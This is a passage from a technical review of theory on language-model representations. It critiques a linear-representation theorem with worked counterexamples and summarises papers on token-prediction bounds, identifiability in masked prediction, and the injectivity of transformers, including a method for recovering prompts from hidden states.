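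Liu and colleagues also assume that the model predicts perfectly and that its shifted unembeddings span the space. Bayes' rule then gives, for every combination c,

p(y|x) p(c|x,y) = p(c|x) p(y|c).

Taking logarithms, averaging over c with weights p(c|y), and subtracting the same equation for the pivot y₀ gives

f(x)·g₀(y) = Σ_c [p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)] log p(c|x) + b(y) − r(x,y).

The term b(y) does not depend on the text. The remainder r(x,y) is the average of log p(c|x,y) with weights p(c|y), minus the corresponding average for y₀. If we stack the equations for d tokens and invert a matrix, as in the last-layer proof, we can write f(x) exactly as a linear function of the log-probabilities log p(c|x), plus a constant and an error term that comes from r.

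The result depends on whether r is negligible, and Liu and colleagues give three conditions for this:

- The text and the next token together almost determine c. The most likely combination has probability 1 − ε, with ε close to 0.
- The distributions p(c|y) and p(c|y₀) are very similar. Their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, must be small compared with 1/|log ε|.
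- For every c, log p(c|x,y) and log p(c|x,y₀) differ by at most δ, with δ close to 0.

They also state that the linear formula is exact when ε = 0, even without the other two conditions. This is wrong unless each token determines c by itself. The average in r includes every combination compatible with the token y, and when ε = 0, all but one of them contribute log 0, which is minus infinity.

An example with one concept shows what happens as ε shrinks. Suppose formal and informal texts are equally common, and the only choice is between "purchase" and "buy". Formal texts use "purchase" with probability 0.6, and informal texts use it with probability 0.4. If a text is formal with probability q, the log-odds of "purchase" against "buy" are log[(0.4 + 0.2q)/(0.6 − 0.2q)], while the linear formula without the remainder gives 0.2 log[q/(1 − q)].

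| Probability that the text is formal | Actual log-odds | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| 0.9 | 0.323 | 0.439 |
| 0.99 | 0.397 | 0.919 |
| 0.999 | 0.405 | 1.381 |

The formula works well while the text leaves the concept uncertain, but it gets worse as the concept becomes clear, which is the case the theorem is supposed to cover. Making the two tokens more alike, as the second condition requires, doesn't help, because the actual log-odds shrink too. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and q = 0.99, the formula still gives 0.092, more than twice the actual value of 0.039.

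The third condition is the weakest premise. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

log [p(y|x)/p(y₀|x)] = log [p(y|c)/p(y₀|c)] − [log p(c|x,y) − log p(c|x,y₀)].

The first term on the right is the same for every text, and the condition keeps the second between −δ and δ. So the log-ratio of two tokens can differ by at most 2δ between any two texts. If the odds change by a factor of 1,000, as they easily can in real text, δ must be at least 3.45. As δ approaches 0, both the odds and the embedding stop depending on the text, the embedding because these tokens' shifted unembeddings span the space. Liu and colleagues motivate the condition only for the relevant combinations, but their proof applies it to all combinations.

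Even if the formula held, it would not let us recover the concepts from an embedding. The conference abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* calls the linear map invertible, but the full paper does not. Thirteen yes-or-no concepts already have 8,192 combinations, and no linear map from 8,192 numbers to an embedding of width 4,096 is invertible.

### What the concept experiments test

Liu and colleagues first trained small networks on artificial data with known yes-or-no concepts. A linear classifier identified the concepts more accurately when the data contained more observed variables, and therefore more information about the concepts. This agrees with the theory, but the classifier only has to separate two groups, which it can do even if the vectors are not linear in the log-probabilities.

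For real models, they used 27 sets of word pairs, such as "actor" and "actress", from Park, Choe and Veitch's work on LLaMA-2. For each set, they computed the average difference between the two words' vectors and trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of word apart. In the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families, the classifier's weights aligned much more with the average difference for the same concept than with those for other concepts. The pattern remained when they computed the differences from one half of the word pairs and trained the classifiers on the other half. They also compared it with classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

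This confirms that the concepts have fairly consistent directions. But when a classifier separates two groups, its direction usually runs roughly from one group's average to the other's, whatever produced the groups. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The test therefore can't distinguish this theorem from other explanations of linear structure.

Liu and colleagues also tried to check the theorem's conditions. They turned the outputs of their 27 classifiers into a probability distribution over the 27 concepts and measured how far the largest probability fell short of 1. This stand-in for ε was at least 0.7473 for 95% of the examples, although the theorem requires ε to be near 0. They describe both this value and the total variation distance times |log ε|, which is at most 0.086, as small. But the product is small because ε is close to 1, which makes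 its logarithm close to 0. With ε = 0.001, the same distance would give a product of about 2.

The stand-in is also crude because the 27 concepts are not mutually exclusive. A word can be both plural and French, so a distribution over the concepts is not a distribution over combinations of them. The measurements don't support the conditions or reliably show how badly the conditions fail.

### Other theories of token prediction

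*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) takes a less ambitious approach. It compares tokens by the contexts in which they occur, which are observable, rather than by hidden concepts. Wang calls the vectors in the output layer token embeddings, but this report calls them unembeddings. If predictions are accurate and some regularity conditions hold, the distance between two tokens' unembeddings gives upper and lower bounds on the Hellinger distance between their distributions of contexts. The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

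This is consistent with the result that predictions do not determine distances between unembeddings, because the bounds contain two constants that depend on the model. If we multiply all unembeddings by 10 and divide all embeddings by 10, the squared distances grow by a factor of 100 and the constants shrink to match. A stretch that is much larger in some directions than in others widens the gap between the two constants, which weakens the bounds. Wang likewise notes that token prediction generally identifies a class of equivalent representations, and suggests that an architecture that repeats the same block would favour the better-behaved members of that class.

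The bounds also include an error term of √(ε/p), where ε is now the prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer token. If the rarer token makes up 0.01% of text, ε must be as low as 0.000001 to keep this term at 0.1. The guarantee is therefore mainly useful for common tokens. In a simulation with 16 groups of related tokens, distances in the model and differences in context had a rank correlation of 0.79.

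The last-layer theorem covers models trained by masked prediction, the training method of BERT, if they make equal predictions. *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* (Cai and Shi, 2026) shows that such a model can reach the lowest possible training loss without learning the true distribution of texts. Suppose half of all texts are code and half are prose, and a model treats 90% as code but is otherwise correct. If the visible tokens always reveal whether a text is code or prose, the model still fills the gaps perfectly, and its loss is as low as possible. Cai and Shi call this mode blindness.

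The error is noticeable only when the context leaves some doubt. If the visible tokens make code 99% likely, the model's probability is 99.9%, and the KL divergence is only 0.013. If every token is hidden, the divergence is 0.51. Cai and Shi prove that a low loss guarantees an accurate overall distribution for every model they consider if and only if training sometimes hides the entire text. They assume that the model's predictions under different masks are consistent with a single distribution, which real masked models do not ensure.

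Next-token prediction does not have this blind spot if training includes the first token, because the losses at all positions add up to the KL divergence for the whole text. But the error can still be hard to notice, because a divergence of 0.51 over a text of 1,000 tokens averages about 0.0005 per token.

### Recovering a prompt from one model's vectors

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's vectors almost always determine the text that produced them. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The probability that two different prompts give exactly the same final vector is zero for a GPT-style transformer with smooth activation functions, random starting weights and any finite number of gradient descent steps.

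The proof uses the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it must be either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a plane. Some choice of weights gives the two prompts different vectors, so the function is zero only on a set with no volume. Random starting weights avoid such a set, and gradient descent cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without volume, so the trained weights avoid it too.

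Exceptions have to be engineered, for example by giving two tokens the same input embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart in the last layer and 0.001 apart in the first, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001.

They also built an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the vectors at every position of one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, then does the same for the second token, and so on. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, recovering a 20-token prompt would take at most a million trials.

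The algorithm needs the model's weights to compute each candidate's vector. Injectivity means that different texts get different vectors within one known model, while identifiability concerns how the vectors of different models with the same predictions are related. The original four-token model and its transformed version are both injective on the four texts. They also make the same predictions, but x₁ is at (1, 2) in one model and at (3, 2) in the other, so the predictions alone don't determine its vector.
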